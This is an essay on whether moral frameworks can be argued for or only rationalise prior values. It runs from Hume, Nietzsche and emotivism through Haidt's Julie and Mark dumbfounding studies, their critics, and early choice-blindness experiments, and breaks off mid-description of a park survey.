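# Moral frameworks and rationalisation: can ethics be argued for, or do arguments only defend what people already value?

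## What the question asks, and what theories of moral motivation say about it

A moral framework, or normative theory, is a general theory of right and wrong whose principles should settle particular cases. Philosophers have argued for such theories since antiquity, and people with no interest in philosophy do something similar when they give reasons for a moral view that someone has challenged. Philosophers have long disagreed about what these reasons accomplish. Some think argument can show that a moral view is correct, or at least better supported than its rivals. Others suspect that the view comes first, from feeling, upbringing or interest, and that people build the argument afterwards to protect it. They call this rationalisation, which means justifying a judgment or an act with a reason that did not in fact lead to it.

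The dispute spans several fields. Normative ethics is the study of which acts are right. Metaethics is the study of what moral judgments are and whether they can be true, and moral psychology is the study of how people reach these judgments and what moves people to act on them.

### Two frameworks and two trolley cases

Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right. Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, so they choose between acts by adding up how well everyone affected would fare under each. The agent's own well-being counts for no more than a stranger's. Promises and rights matter only insofar as they affect people's well-being.

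Deontologists hold that morality requires or forbids some acts even when breaking the rule would have better results. A deontologist may refuse to convict an innocent man even if convicting him would prevent a riot that would kill several people. Deontologists disagree about how firm such rules are. Some treat the ban on killing the innocent as absolute, and others think that a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Immanuel Kant, the most influential of them, tried to derive duties from reason alone.

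Philosophers often compare the two frameworks using a pair of cases that Judith Jarvis Thomson adapted from examples by Philippa Foot. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, there is no side track, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push another bystander off a bridge into its path. Both cases involve a choice between one death and five, so a utilitarian who looks only at the deaths has to approve of both acts. Many people approve of diverting the trolley but condemn the push.

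One attempt to explain why they might be right is the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker if they aim to save their own lives and use no more force than necessary. A traditional Catholic version has four conditions: the act must be good or indifferent in itself; the agent must permit the bad effect without willing it; the bad effect must not bring about the good one; and the good effect must be important enough to make up for the bad. In Switch, the death on the side track doesn't help save the five, who would have been just as safe if that track had been empty. In Footbridge, the rescue works only because a body stops the trolley, so the push fails the third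 condition.

It is an open question whether the doctrine explains the difference. Thomson changed her mind in 2008 and argued that a bystander may not turn the switch either. Another difficulty is that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, as Joshua Knobe found. If a man diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman, a reader may want to say that he meant to kill the workman but that the bystander in Switch did not, even though the death does nothing to help the rescue in either case. That reader has used a moral verdict to decide what counts as a means and what counts as a side effect, so the doctrine cannot have produced the verdict.

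### Three claims, and a test

Sceptics about moral argument think this happens generally. Their thesis contains three claims, which need separate support. The causal claim is that people usually come up with their reasons after making the judgment. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt built a model of moral judgment around this claim. The epistemic claim is that judgments formed this way are unjustified. The universal claim is that all moral judgments are like this, including philosophers' considered conclusions.

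None of these entails the next. Suppose a teacher walks into the staff room and finds a colleague reading a pupil's diary aloud for laughs. She judges at once that this is wrong. Her judgment is a moral intuition, meaning that it comes to mind without conscious reasoning. Only when the colleague asks what the problem is does she say that the pupil wrote in confidence and will feel humiliated. The causal claim is true of her. But the breach of confidence may be exactly what she reacted to, as an experienced driver brakes for a hazard before naming it, and then her judgment may be justified. In that case her reason did lead her to the judgment, even though she put it into words afterwards, so it is post hoc but not a rationalisation.

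Suppose instead that the teacher has loathed this colleague for years and would have condemned whatever he was reading. Her judgment, as she formed it, is then unjustified, even though someone else could properly reach the same verdict from the reason she gives. But we can't generalise from this case to all moral judgments. The next week, the same teacher might join a committee deciding whether the school should share pupils' records with a research team, start with no opinion, and form one from the arguments on each side.

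A sceptic might answthat the teacher brings her values to that meeting, since she already cares about privacy and about useful research. That is true, but it doesn't make her argument a rationalisation, because every argument needs premises. The trolley will kill five people if nobody acts and one if somebody turns the switch, but to conclude anything about what the bystander ought to do, we also need a premise such as that one ought to prevent the greater number of deaths. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), complained that moral writers move from statements with "is" to statements with "ought" without explaining how the second could be deduced from the first. His point is usually summarised as no "ought" follows from "is" alone. So a moral argument starts from some value, much as a proof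 in geometry starts from axioms. The teacher would be rationalising if the value she cited had played no part in her judgment, for example if she invoked privacy against the research team but forgot about it when she wanted to look through the records herself.

We can test whether a judgment is responsive to reasons by seeing whether it changes once someone shows that the reason for it is false or irrelevant. Suppose the colleague explains that the pupil wrote the diary as a comic monologue for the school show and asked him to try it out on the staff. If the teacher withdraws her objection, it did depend on the breach of confidence and the humiliation. If she instead says that diaries are unsuitable for staff rooms, and then that the noise is inconsiderate, her stated reasons probably had no effect on her judgment. The test doesn't depend on timing, so an intuition can pass it.

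The test can mislead in both directions. Someone with two good reasons for a judgment may be right to keep it after losing one of them, so a fair test has to remove every reason the person gives or look for a drop in confidence. A person can also pass the test with bad reasons. Someone who condemns a neighbour because of a rumour, and would stop if the rumour proved false, is responsive to reasons but may still be careless about evidence.

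### Hume on reason and passion

Under Hume's theory, a judgment can pass this test and still get all its motivating force from feeling. In the second book of the *Treatise*, Hume divided reasoning into two kinds: reasoning about relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and reasoning about causes and effects, which people learn from experience. He argued that neither supplies a motive by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market; without some such purpose, he would have no interest in the total. Knowledge of causes can guide a person towards what he wants or away from what he fears, but it cannot move someone who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect. Reason also cannot oppose a passion, because only a contrary impulse can do that and reason alone cannot produce one. Hume therefore said that reason is and ought to be the "slave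 of the passions".

Hume supported this by arguing that passions, unlike beliefs, do not represent the world and so cannot conflict with the truth. Anger represents nothing, any more than thirst does. People can call a passion unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it depends on a belief in something that does not exist or when the person acting on it chooses means that will not achieve the end. Without such a mistake, he wrote, even a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not go against reason. When there is a mistake, the passion ends as soon as the person recognises it. For example, a man who longs for a fruit stops longing for it when he learns that it tastes bad.

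In the third book Hume applied this to morals. He argued that moral views move people to act, that reason alone moves nobody, and that moral views therefore do not come from reason alone. He asked his readers to examine a wilful murder and look for the fact that makes it vicious. He predicted that they would find motives, passions and thoughts, but no vice until they looked into themselves and noticed a feeling of disapproval. What he meant by this and his other main theses is still hotly debated, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*. On one reading, a person who calls an act vicious is reporting a feeling, and on another the person is expressing it.

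Hume came close to the idea of rationalisation in a remark about calm passions. Passions such as benevolence and the love of life cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for conclusions of reason, so someone can be honestly wrong about where a moral view came from. But Hume did not think moral feeling was disguised self-interest. He held that a feeling is moral only if it comes from considering a character in general, apart from one's own interest, and that a person "of temper and judgment" can respect the good qualities of an enemy who is doing him harm. He thought argument could correct only beliefs about facts and about means, but most moral disputes involve many of both.

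### Nietzsche's charge against philosophers

Hume's theory is about what reasoning can do, but Friedrich Nietzsche was concerned with how philosophers actually use it. In section 5 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he accused them of pretending to have reached their opinions by cold and impartial logic, when in fact they begin with a prejudice, usually a refined version of their heart's desire, and defend it with arguments "sought out after the event". He called them advocates who do not want the name. For example, he attributed Kant's path to the categorical imperative, the supreme principle of duty in Kant's theory, to hypocrisy, and he saw Spinoza's apparatus of mathematical proof as the armour of a timid recluse. In section 6 he generalised the claim, writing that every great philosophy so far has been its author's involuntary autobiography, and that anyone who wants to understand even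 a very abstruse piece of metaphysics should first ask what morality the author is aiming at.

This is the causal claim, applied to the people with the most training in argument. It is also close to the universal claim, though Nietzsche made an exception for scholars and scientists, who he allowed might have a small independent drive for knowledge that runs like clockwork. His evidence is thin, because he infers philosophers' characters from their books and gives no case of a philosopher who lost an argument and kept the conclusion. The epistemic claim doesn't follow from anything he wrote there either. An advocate who takes a case before seeing the evidence can still argue it soundly, and a court finds out whether he has by examining the argument. Perhaps this would not have bothered Nietzsche, since in section 4 he had already denied that the falseness of an opinion is an objection to it,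 and had asked how far the opinion furthers life. On his view, an argument is still useful as evidence about the person who made it.

### Emotivism: Ayer and Stevenson

In the 1930s A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson turned the view that morality is a matter of feeling into a theory of moral language known as emotivism. Emotivism is a form of non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are attitudes such as approval, whereas cognitivists hold that they are beliefs, which can be true or false.

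In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer began from the principle that a statement about the world has meaning only if experience could verify it. Moral statements do not meet this requirement. Ayer argued that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the other person stole the money, and that the word "wrongly" works like a tone of horror. It expresses the speaker's disapproval without reporting it, so it adds nothing that could be true or false.

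G. E. Moore had objected to earlier theories in this family that they would make it impossible to argue about values, which people obviously do. Ayer agreed that his theory had this consequence, but denied that people really argue about values. When they seem to, he said, they are arguing about facts: what the agent's motive was, what the act led to, what the circumstances were. They hope that an opponent who gets the facts right will come to feel as they do, and because most opponents have had much the same upbringing, this often works. They can also appeal to consistency. If an opponent disapproves of all acts of a certain kind, it is a question of fact whether a particular act is of that kind. But if the opponent's basic values are different, Ayer thought, there is no basis for argument and the parties end up abusing each other. In 1979 he said of the whole book that "nearly all of it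 was false". *Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (2010), a retrospective that reports this remark, says the real fault was that Ayer had made the issues too simple.

Stevenson's version is less simple. *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) sets three requirements for an account of "good". People must be able to disagree about what is good, scientific method alone must not be enough to discover it, and goodness must have a "magnetism", so that recognising a thing as good makes a person more inclined to favour it. Stevenson's solution was that people use moral words mainly to influence one another. Someone who tells a man that he ought not to steal is trying to get him to disapprove of stealing. Moral disagreement is then a disagreement in interest, or in attitude, as Stevenson later called it. One person is for something, another is against it, and neither is content to leave the other's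 attitude as it is. Two friends who cannot agree whether to go to the cinema or a concert disagree in this way, though neither has said anything false. They can still give reasons, as when one mentions that Greta Garbo is on at the cinema and the other that Toscanini is conducting Beethoven. Evidence can bring them together as far as their attitudes depend on beliefs.

Stevenson imagined a sympathetic man and a cold one who know every consequence of a public dole for the poor and still disagree about whether it is good. He thought that no rational method could settle this, and that the sympathetic man could only describe the sufferings of the poor movingly enough to make the other begin to feel for them. Stevenson called this persuasion and saw no reason to scorn it.

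The distinction between reason and persuasion is less clear than it looks, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Stevenson's later book *Ethics and Language* (1944) defined a reason as any statement of fact that a speaker considers likely to alter attitudes. On that definition, the responsiveness test shows whether a reason is effective, but there is little basis for objecting to a reason that sways people when it should not, such as a true remark about a defendant's accent. According to the New World Encyclopedia, R. M. Hare developed a rival theory in 1952 to defend rational moral argument against what he saw as Stevenson's encouragement of "propaganda". Hare was a non-cognitivist too, so non-cognitivists also disagree with one another about how much argument can do.

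### Smith's three propositions

Stevenson's "magnetism" is one side of a puzzle that Michael Smith made the subject of *The Moral Problem* (1994). Three propositions each look plausible, and they do not seem to fit together. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) has a compact statement of them; slightly expanded, they are:

1. Moral judgments are beliefs (cognitivism).
2. Sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it (motivational internalism).
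3. Motivation needs a desire as well as a belief, and a person can have the belief without the desire (the Humean theory of motivation).

Someone who judges that she ought to keep a promise has a belief, according to the first proposition. According to the third, she could have that belief without any desire that would move her to act on it. She could then make the judgment and feel no motivation at all, which the second proposition rules out.

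Non-cognitivists such as Ayer, Stevenson and Hare drop the first proposition. If a moral judgment is itself an attitude, whoever makes it is already motivated to some degree, so convincing people also motivates them. The difficulty is in convincing them, because an argument then has to change a person's attitude by appealing to other attitudes they already have. Although Smith is a critic of non-cognitivism, his *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) grants that non-cognitivists can recognise rational pressure to make one's basic moral attitudes general, coherent and unified. An argument can help by showing where those attitudes clash. Keeping the first proposition does not guarantee that any moral judgments are true. J. L. Mackie thought that moral judgments are beliefs but are systematically false, because they ascribe to acts a built-in power to direct and motivate that nothing in the world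 has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) compares moral talk, on this view, to talk about unicorns.

Externalists reject the second proposition; PhilPapers lists David Brink's defence of this view as recommended reading. Their favourite example is the amoralist, who sincerely judges that an act is wrong but does not care. Adina Roskies (2003) added evidence from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. These patients seem to make normal moral judgments without the usual motivation, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* presents them as a challenge to the strong form of internalism. Internalists can reply that such people only repeat what others call wrong. It is hard to think of an observation that would show which description is correct.

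Most people are not like that, and externalists must explain why moral judgment moves them so reliably. According to Tenenbaum, they usually answer that people have a standing desire to be moral, which combines with a belief about which acts are right. On this view, argument can change what people do by changing the belief, but even a flawless argument would give someone without the desire a true belief and no motive to act on it. Smith objected that this gives good people the wrong motive, because a woman would help her friend out of a desire to do whatever is right, when she ought to be thinking of her friend.

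Anti-Humeans, among them Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy, reject the third proposition. They think that a moral belief can move a person directly, or can produce the desire that does. Of the three views, this is the only one on which argument could move someone without the help of an existing desire, and Kant's theory needs it. Humeans object that people with the same moral beliefs often differ in how far they are moved. Some anti-Humeans answer that those people do not fully share the belief, because a virtuous person understands the situation in a way that the unmoved person does not. This answer makes every failure of motivation a failure of understanding, which is hard to accept of people who seem to know quite well that they are doing wrong. Even on the anti-Humean view, other motives can outweigh a moral belief, and hardly any contemporary philosopher denies that they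 sometimes do.

Smith tried to keep all three propositions by weakening the second. He holds that to judge an act right is roughly to believe that one would want oneself to do it if one's desires were well informed, coherent and unified, and so beyond reasoned criticism. Someone who believes this but lacks the desire fails by her own standard, so the belief will motivate her as far as she is rational. This gives everyone the same morality only if all fully rational people would arrive at the same basic desires. Smith still regards the puzzle as the central one in metaethics, but he now calls his original approach a dead end and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

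Which of these theories is correct matters a great deal for a person who cares about nothing that an argument could appeal to. But most people care about many things, and for them an emotivist and an anti-Humean can expect the same result. For example, if the teacher learns that the pupil asked for the diary to be read out, her disapproval should disappear.

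## The Julie and Mark story: keeping a moral judgment after the reasons run out

Psychologists have studied what people do when someone rebuts their reasons for a moral judgment one by one. The best-known study uses a short story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who are travelling in France on their summer vacation from college. One night, alone in a cabin near the beach, they decide it would be fun to have sex. Julie is already taking birth control pills, and Mark also uses a condom. They both enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer. The listener has to say whether what they did was OK.

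### The first interviews

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, put the story to students at the University of Virginia. They had written it so that the usual objections about harm would not apply. When a student condemned the siblings, the interviewer argued back, mainly by pointing out that no harm was done and that an act is not wrong just because it is disgusting. Afterwards the students rated how confused, irritated and confident they were, and how far they had relied on reasoning or gut feeling. Lund University issued the report, but later writers usually call it unpublished, and they disagree about whether the study had 30 or 31 participants.

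At the start, 20% of the students accepted what Julie and Mark did, and by the end 32% did, so the arguments persuaded about four people. The other 68% still condemned the act, and many of them showed what the experimenters called moral dumbfounding, which means keeping a judgment without being able to give a reason for it. They mentioned inbreeding and then remembered the contraception, or predicted emotional damage and then remembered that the siblings felt closer. Eventually they said they couldn't explain it and just knew it was wrong.

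The students also faced four other tasks, which Stephen Butterfill describes in lecture slides also titled *Moral Dumbfounding*. One was a story about a woman who cooks and eats a piece of a human cadaver from the pathology lab where she works. In another, the experimenter dipped a sterilised cockroach in a glass of juice and invited the students to drink it. A third offered them two dollars to sign away their souls on a sheet of paper marked as not legally binding. The last was the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. The experimenters used it as a control because they expected it to make people reason. Students did make the fewest bare declarations, such as "It's just wrong", about Heinz, and significantly more about Julie and Mark.

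Haidt and Björklund later mentioned a second experiment, in which half the participants had to do an attention task at the same time. The task made them more dumbfounded but did not change their judgments or make them easier to persuade. If conscious reasoning had produced the judgments, a distraction should have changed some of them. The 2000 report does not include the data, though, so it is hard to give the result much weight.

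### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, used the story to introduce a general theory, the social intuitionist model. He holds that quick intuitions cause moral judgments and that reasoning follows when somebody needs it. The model has six links, which connect the intuitions, judgments and reasoning of one person with those of another:

1. *Intuitive judgment.* A person hears about an event, and a verdict comes to mind without any awareness of steps leading to it.
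2. *Post hoc reasoning.* She searches for arguments that support the verdict she already has.
3. *Reasoned persuasion.* She gives these arguments to someone else. Haidt thinks they sometimes work, but by triggering a new intuition in the listener, not by logical force.
4. *Social persuasion.* The mere fact that her friends or allies have made a judgment draws her towards it, even if they give no reasons.
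5. *Reasoned judgment.* She reasons her way to a verdict that overrides her intuition. Haidt thinks this is rare and happens mainly when the intuition is weak and she has attention to spare.
6. *Private reflection.* While thinking a case over, she has a second intuition that conflicts with the first, often because she has imagined being in someone else's position.

The first four links are the core of the model. Haidt added the last two because some people, philosophers especially, do seem to change their minds by thinking alone.

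Haidt's model leaves more room for argument than the Julie and Mark interviews might suggest. Suppose a friend complains that Robert, who is also your friend, mistreated her. As you trade reasons, one of you may come to see his conduct in a better or worse light, and if either of you began without a strong view, you will probably move closer to agreement. Haidt also cites Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which got white Americans to see and feel that segregation was unjust. But he doubts that people often question their own moral judgments in private, and he compares disputes with committed opponents to shadow-boxing, because refuting their arguments is unlikely to change their minds.

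The third link isn't obviously an alternative to reasoning. If you stop blaming Robert once you learn that he had already apologised, Haidt can say that the news triggered a new intuition. But your judgment also depended on a reason and changed when that reason failed, so it was responsive to reasons in the sense defined earlier. The model describes how quickly the change happens and how it feels, but not whether the change is sensible.

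### The evidence behind the model

Haidt gave four grounds for doubting that reasoning causes moral judgments. The first was that people evaluate things quickly. They react to words, faces and photographs within a quarter of a second, and the impressions they form from five seconds of someone's behaviour are almost the same as those they form with more time. The second was that people reason with a bias towards what they already believe. When students with strong opinions about the death penalty read research on both sides, they accepted the studies that agreed with them and looked hard for faults in the others. Haidt concluded that a person defending a moral view is more like a lawyer defending a client than a judge.

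Haidt also argued that people are bad at knowing why they do things. In one experiment, Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave some volunteers a dummy pill before a series of electric shocks and told them it would produce the same symptoms as a shock. These volunteers put up with four times as much shock as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for their racing hearts. Most of them denied having thought about the pill at all, and one suggested that he had got used to shocks by building radios as a boy. Haidt thinks people explain their moral judgments in much the same way, by choosing a plausible reason from those they have learned from their culture.

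His last argument was about how people behave. People whom researchers had identified as exceptionally moral scored no higher than others on tests of moral reasoning, and psychopaths can reason well and know the rules but do not care about them.

Much of this evidence comes from outside morality, as Haidt acknowledged, and he offered the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. The grounds also support different conclusions. The speed of a judgment is a poor guide to whether it is a good one, since the teacher who objected to the diary reading was quick too. The evidence about conduct concerns what motivates people, and someone could work out by reasoning alone that an act is wrong and still not care. The findings on bias and false explanations come closest to showing rationalisation, but even from these Haidt drew no conclusion about how people ought to judge. He described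 his claim as purely descriptive and noted that following intuitions often leads to bad or even disastrous public policy.

Some direct evidence about morality came from a 1993 study in which Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. People's statements that watching an act would bother them predicted their condemnation of it better than their claims about harm did. But this is a correlation, and Haidt himself warned against inferring causes from correlations. Other researchers had found that opponents of abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, and had concluded that the belief explains the opposition. Haidt replied that the opposition could just as well explain the belief. By the same reasoning, people may be disturbed by an act because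 they already think it wrong.

### Whether listeners believed that nobody was harmed

The interviews can show that people judge without reasons only if the listeners accept that Julie and Mark came to no harm. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 undergraduates to rate from 0 to 100 how believable they found the story's assurances. The students gave an average rating of 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep the secret. They gave 37 to the claim that the siblings would never do it again, 25 to the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them. Every student rated at least one of these at 40 or less.

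A defender of the original study could say that the interviewer's arguments are meant to remove such doubts. So in a second study Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students, following the original procedure fairly closely. Twenty-one disapproved of the act. They picked their reasons from a printed list of five kinds of harm and could add their own. Two of them said they had no strong reason, so the interviewer told only the other 19 that the siblings had consented, had no regrets and had taken every precaution, and that it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None of the 19 changed their verdict.

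The number of reasons they listed did fall, from an average of 2.04 to 0.28. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt that the act was wrong. On the last page, however, all 21 said they could not believe that there would be no bad consequences, and 19 said the same about the relationship, so they still held the reasons they had just given up.

When the interviewers pointed this out to the 17 students whose answers clashed most clearly, all of them agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to, or had understood that they were supposed to answer as if no harm could happen. This is plausible, because people discussing an imaginary case usually accept its terms out of politeness. But the only evidence for it is what the students said about their own behaviour to an interviewer who had just caught them in an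 inconsistency. Such explanations can be sincere and still wrong, as the volunteers' explanation was in the shock experiment.

The students' most common reason, chosen by 12 of the 21, was that the act *could have* harmed the siblings emotionally. Telling them that no harm occurred does not answer this. Royzman and colleagues argue that someone can condemn Julie and Mark for taking a reckless risk, just as someone can condemn a drunk driver who got home safely. They credit the philosopher Daniel Jacobson with the related point that the talk of contraception is a distraction, because the main danger was to the siblings' relationship. Even so, most students who had given this kind of reason dropped it.

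Ten students said that incest breaks a moral rule. The original experimenters would have counted some of their answers, such as "It's immoral", as unsupported declarations. Royzman and colleagues treat them as badly worded principles. I think neither side is quite right, because the verdict does follow from the premise "incest is wrong", but the premise is so close to the verdict that it would not help anyone who doubted it.

 

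Royzman and colleagues later asked people who thought norm-breaking was inherently wrong why they thought so, and 71% mentioned bad consequences for people in general. Many of them therefore had a further reason for the rule.

Their third study looked for people who condemned the act without a reason. Fifty-three students first said whether the act was OK, and 68% said it was not. Four weeks later they were asked whether they could believe that it was harmless, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only when it harms someone or even when it harms nobody. Only 14 students accepted that the act was harmless and held that breaking a norm is wrong only when it causes harm, and ten of them had approved of the act.

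The researchers interviewed the remaining four. One woman withdrew her judgment and another gave up the principle. A man explained that by "not OK" he had only meant that society disapproves. Another man admitted that his answers were inconsistent but kept all of them. That left one dumbfounded person out of 53, which Royzman and colleagues describe as not significantly different from zero.

The figure of one in 53 makes the effect look rarer than the study can show, because most of the 53 either approved of the act or had a reason against it, so they could not have been dumbfounded. The ten students who had no reason to condemn the siblings are better evidence, and they did not condemn them. Students' disgust also predicted their disapproval on its own, but not once the researchers accounted for whether a student expected the siblings' relationship to suffer.

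These results are still correlations, and Royzman and colleagues accept that some people may have judged the act wrong first and then inferred that it must do harm, as Kurt Gray and colleagues found people do with other supposedly harmless wrongs. Such a person sincerely believes her reason, so she is not dumbfounded, but she may well be rationalising.

### Endorsing a reason and relying on it

McHugh, McGann and colleagues built their reply on this possibility in *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020). They imagine two friends, John and Pat, looking for something to do. John suggests a swim, and Pat says it's too much effort. John agrees and adds that a surfing competition will have filled the beach anyway, and Pat replies, "Yeah exactly!" Pat endorses the point about the crowd, but it had nothing to do with his decision. In the same way, a student who ticks a box about harm may be accepting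 a reason that played no part in her judgment.

They also objected to the final interviews in the earlier study. Four out of 53 is significantly more than zero, and the number fell to one only after the researchers confronted people with their inconsistencies and invited them to revise their answers. If social pressure can make people look dumbfounded, it may also have led people in these interviews to change their answers to look consistent.

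McHugh and colleagues ran three studies online, without an interviewer. After reading the story and a set of counterarguments, participants chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong, it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers counted only the last answer as dumbfounded. They then compared three rules for deciding who had a reason and should be excluded from the count. The first, Royzman and colleagues' rule, excluded anyone who endorsed either the harm principle or the norm principle. The second excluded people only if they had also mentioned the principle in their own words when asked to explain their judgment just after reading the story. The third and strictest kept that condition and, for the harm principle, excluded people only if they also applied it to other cases by condemning risky activities in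 general, boxing, and contact sports such as rugby.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 110 | 111 | 502 |
| Dumbfounded, before any exclusions | 20 | 21 | 88 |
| Excluding those who endorsed a principle | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 84 |
| Excluding those who endorsed and stated it | 8 of 52 | 9 of 61 | 52 of 294 |
| Also requiring consistent use of the harm principle | not tested | 10 of 73 | 69 of 345 |

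The researchers' best argument for the new rules concerns the people who saw nothing wrong with the act. In the largest study, 66 of these 125 people had endorsed a principle that was supposed to explain why people condemn the act, so endorsing a principle is poor evidence that it produces a judgment. Under the second rule, the number of such people wrongly excluded fell to seven.

But part of that improvement is automatic, because the new rules exclude far fewer people of every kind. They also readmit people who thought the siblings would suffer but had not written it down when first asked. The sports questions are an even stricter test. Only one of the 111 people in the second study met the full standard for the harm principle, but a person can object to endangering a family relationship without objecting to rugby. McHugh and colleagues accept that people may hold narrower principles about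 particular harms. So although the 69 people in the last row said they could not think of a reason, the study does not establish that they had none.

### Other countries and other stories

Nearly all of this research used Western participants and one story. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, gave the same kind of online test to people in other countries and added cases, including Heinz and Footbridge. Among 42 Chinese students, 17% gave the dumbfounded answer about Julie and Mark, 21% about Footbridge and 31% about the woman who eats part of a cadaver. A separate group of 123 Chinese students read only the cadaver story, and 38% gave that answer. Among 181 Indians, the figures were 18% for Julie and Mark, 26% for Footbridge and 24% for the cadaver story.

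The third sample had 253 people, mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. The researchers thought the incest and cadaver stories might offend these participants, so they replaced them with two milder ones, about a broken promise to a dying mother and a family that eats its dead dog. Nine per cent gave the dumbfounded answer about the promise, 16% about the dog and 19% about Footbridge. The study therefore shows that people outside the West give this answer too, but it did not test how people in that region would respond to Julie and Mark.

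The Footbridge results complicate the usual reading of dumbfounding. The push kills a man, which is an obvious reason to condemn it. Yet after reading arguments in favour of pushing, about a quarter of the Indian participants said they could not think of a reason. Some may have meant that they had no reason good enough to beat those arguments. If so, people can choose this answer even when they have a reason.

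In the notes to his slides, also titled *Moral Dumbfounding*, Butterfill makes a different complaint about the 2015 studies. The original experimenters had predicted that harmless taboo cases would dumbfound people *more often* than Heinz would, but Royzman and colleagues never included Heinz. The Indian results partly fit that prediction, since only 11% gave the dumbfounded answer about Heinz. But the Chinese sample showed no significant difference between the stories, and Footbridge is not harmless. In his 2025–26 slides, Butterfill calls the evidence for dumbfounding "not rock solid" but thinks dumbfounding probably occurs.

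### From having no answer to having no reason

Even a clear case of dumbfounding would show only that a person cannot state a reason. In January 2016, a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. The chair called the idea "abhorrent". McHugh and colleagues suggest that a member might have been dumbfounded if someone had pressed for a justification. But a member might also have had a good concern about power within families and never have needed to put it into words.

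People can also forget reasons that once guided them. In a 2003 reply to Haidt, David Pizarro and Paul Bloom argued that deliberation can shape a person's later intuitions. For example, a medical student may learn why doctors need a patient's consent and apply that rule to many cases. Twenty years later, she sees a colleague use a sedated patient for teaching without the patient's consent, and she knows at once that it is wrong. She may justify her judgment poorly if asked on the spot, but her earlier reasoning still helps explain it.

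McHugh and colleagues include this process in their theory, in which making a moral judgment means putting an act into a category. People can learn to do this by applying a rule deliberately until it becomes automatic, but they can also learn it without any rule. If a coworker passes on something he heard in confidence, a listener may change the subject and decide to tell him less in future, without thinking the word "wrong". On this theory, taboos cause dumbfounding because people get plenty of practice in condemning them but little in discussing why.

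Haidt gives deliberation a smaller role in forming intuitions. He thinks evolution supplies some of them in outline and children fill in the rest by taking part in the customs around them. Children in the Indian state of Orissa (now Odisha), for instance, learn where to remove their shoes and who may enter the inner part of a temple, and come to feel that purity matters long before they hear a doctrine about it. The dumbfounding interviews cannot show which account is right, because people who have forgotten their reasons and people who never had any will both say that they just know.

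An educated intuition can still be wrong about a particular case. Suppose people learned to condemn incest because it leads to birth defects and exploitation. Someone who accepts that neither is possible in the case of Julie and Mark, and has no other objection, should at least become less confident. If her disapproval stays just as strong, those reasons explain how she came to have it but no longer support it.

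Giving people an argument and seeing whether its quality matters is a better test than asking them for their reasons. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene did this with the Julie and Mark story in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012). Some participants read a strong argument for accepting the act: people evolved to feel disgust at incest because it produces unhealthy children, and contraception removed that danger here. Others read a weak one, that the siblings' lovemaking adds to the amount of love in the world. Some could answer immediately, and the rest had to wait two minutes. Among those who had to wait, the strong argument made people more accepting of the act than the weak one did, but the argument's quality made little difference to those who answered immediately.

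One experiment with one story is limited evidence, and a change in average ratings does not mean that most people changed their minds. But disgust at incest is among the strongest moral intuitions, and Haidt had expected reasoning to override intuitions mainly when they were weak. He could answer that the experimenters supplied the argument, so this was persuasion by other people, which his third link allows. He would then have to explain why the better argument triggered the stronger intuition, and why this took two minutes.

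## Experiments that change the conclusion to see whether the justification follows

Paxton, Ungar and Greene gave people different arguments and measured the effect on their conclusions. Other psychologists have done the reverse, changing the conclusion and then looking at the reasons people give. Some secretly swap a person's answer for the opposite one, while others change a detail of the case to make one verdict more welcome. If someone finds the swapped answer on her own form and defends it as fluently as she would have defended her original answer, her reasons cannot have led her to it, because she never chose it.

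### A survey that reverses people's answers

Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden call it "choice blindness" when people fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. In their first experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes handed them the other photograph. Many did not notice the switch and explained why they had preferred the face they were given.

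Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people walking through a park and gave them a clipboard with twelve moral statements on two pages to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Of these people, 81 rated general principles, such as that an act can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent, and 79 rated issues from the Swedish news, such as whether the government may monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

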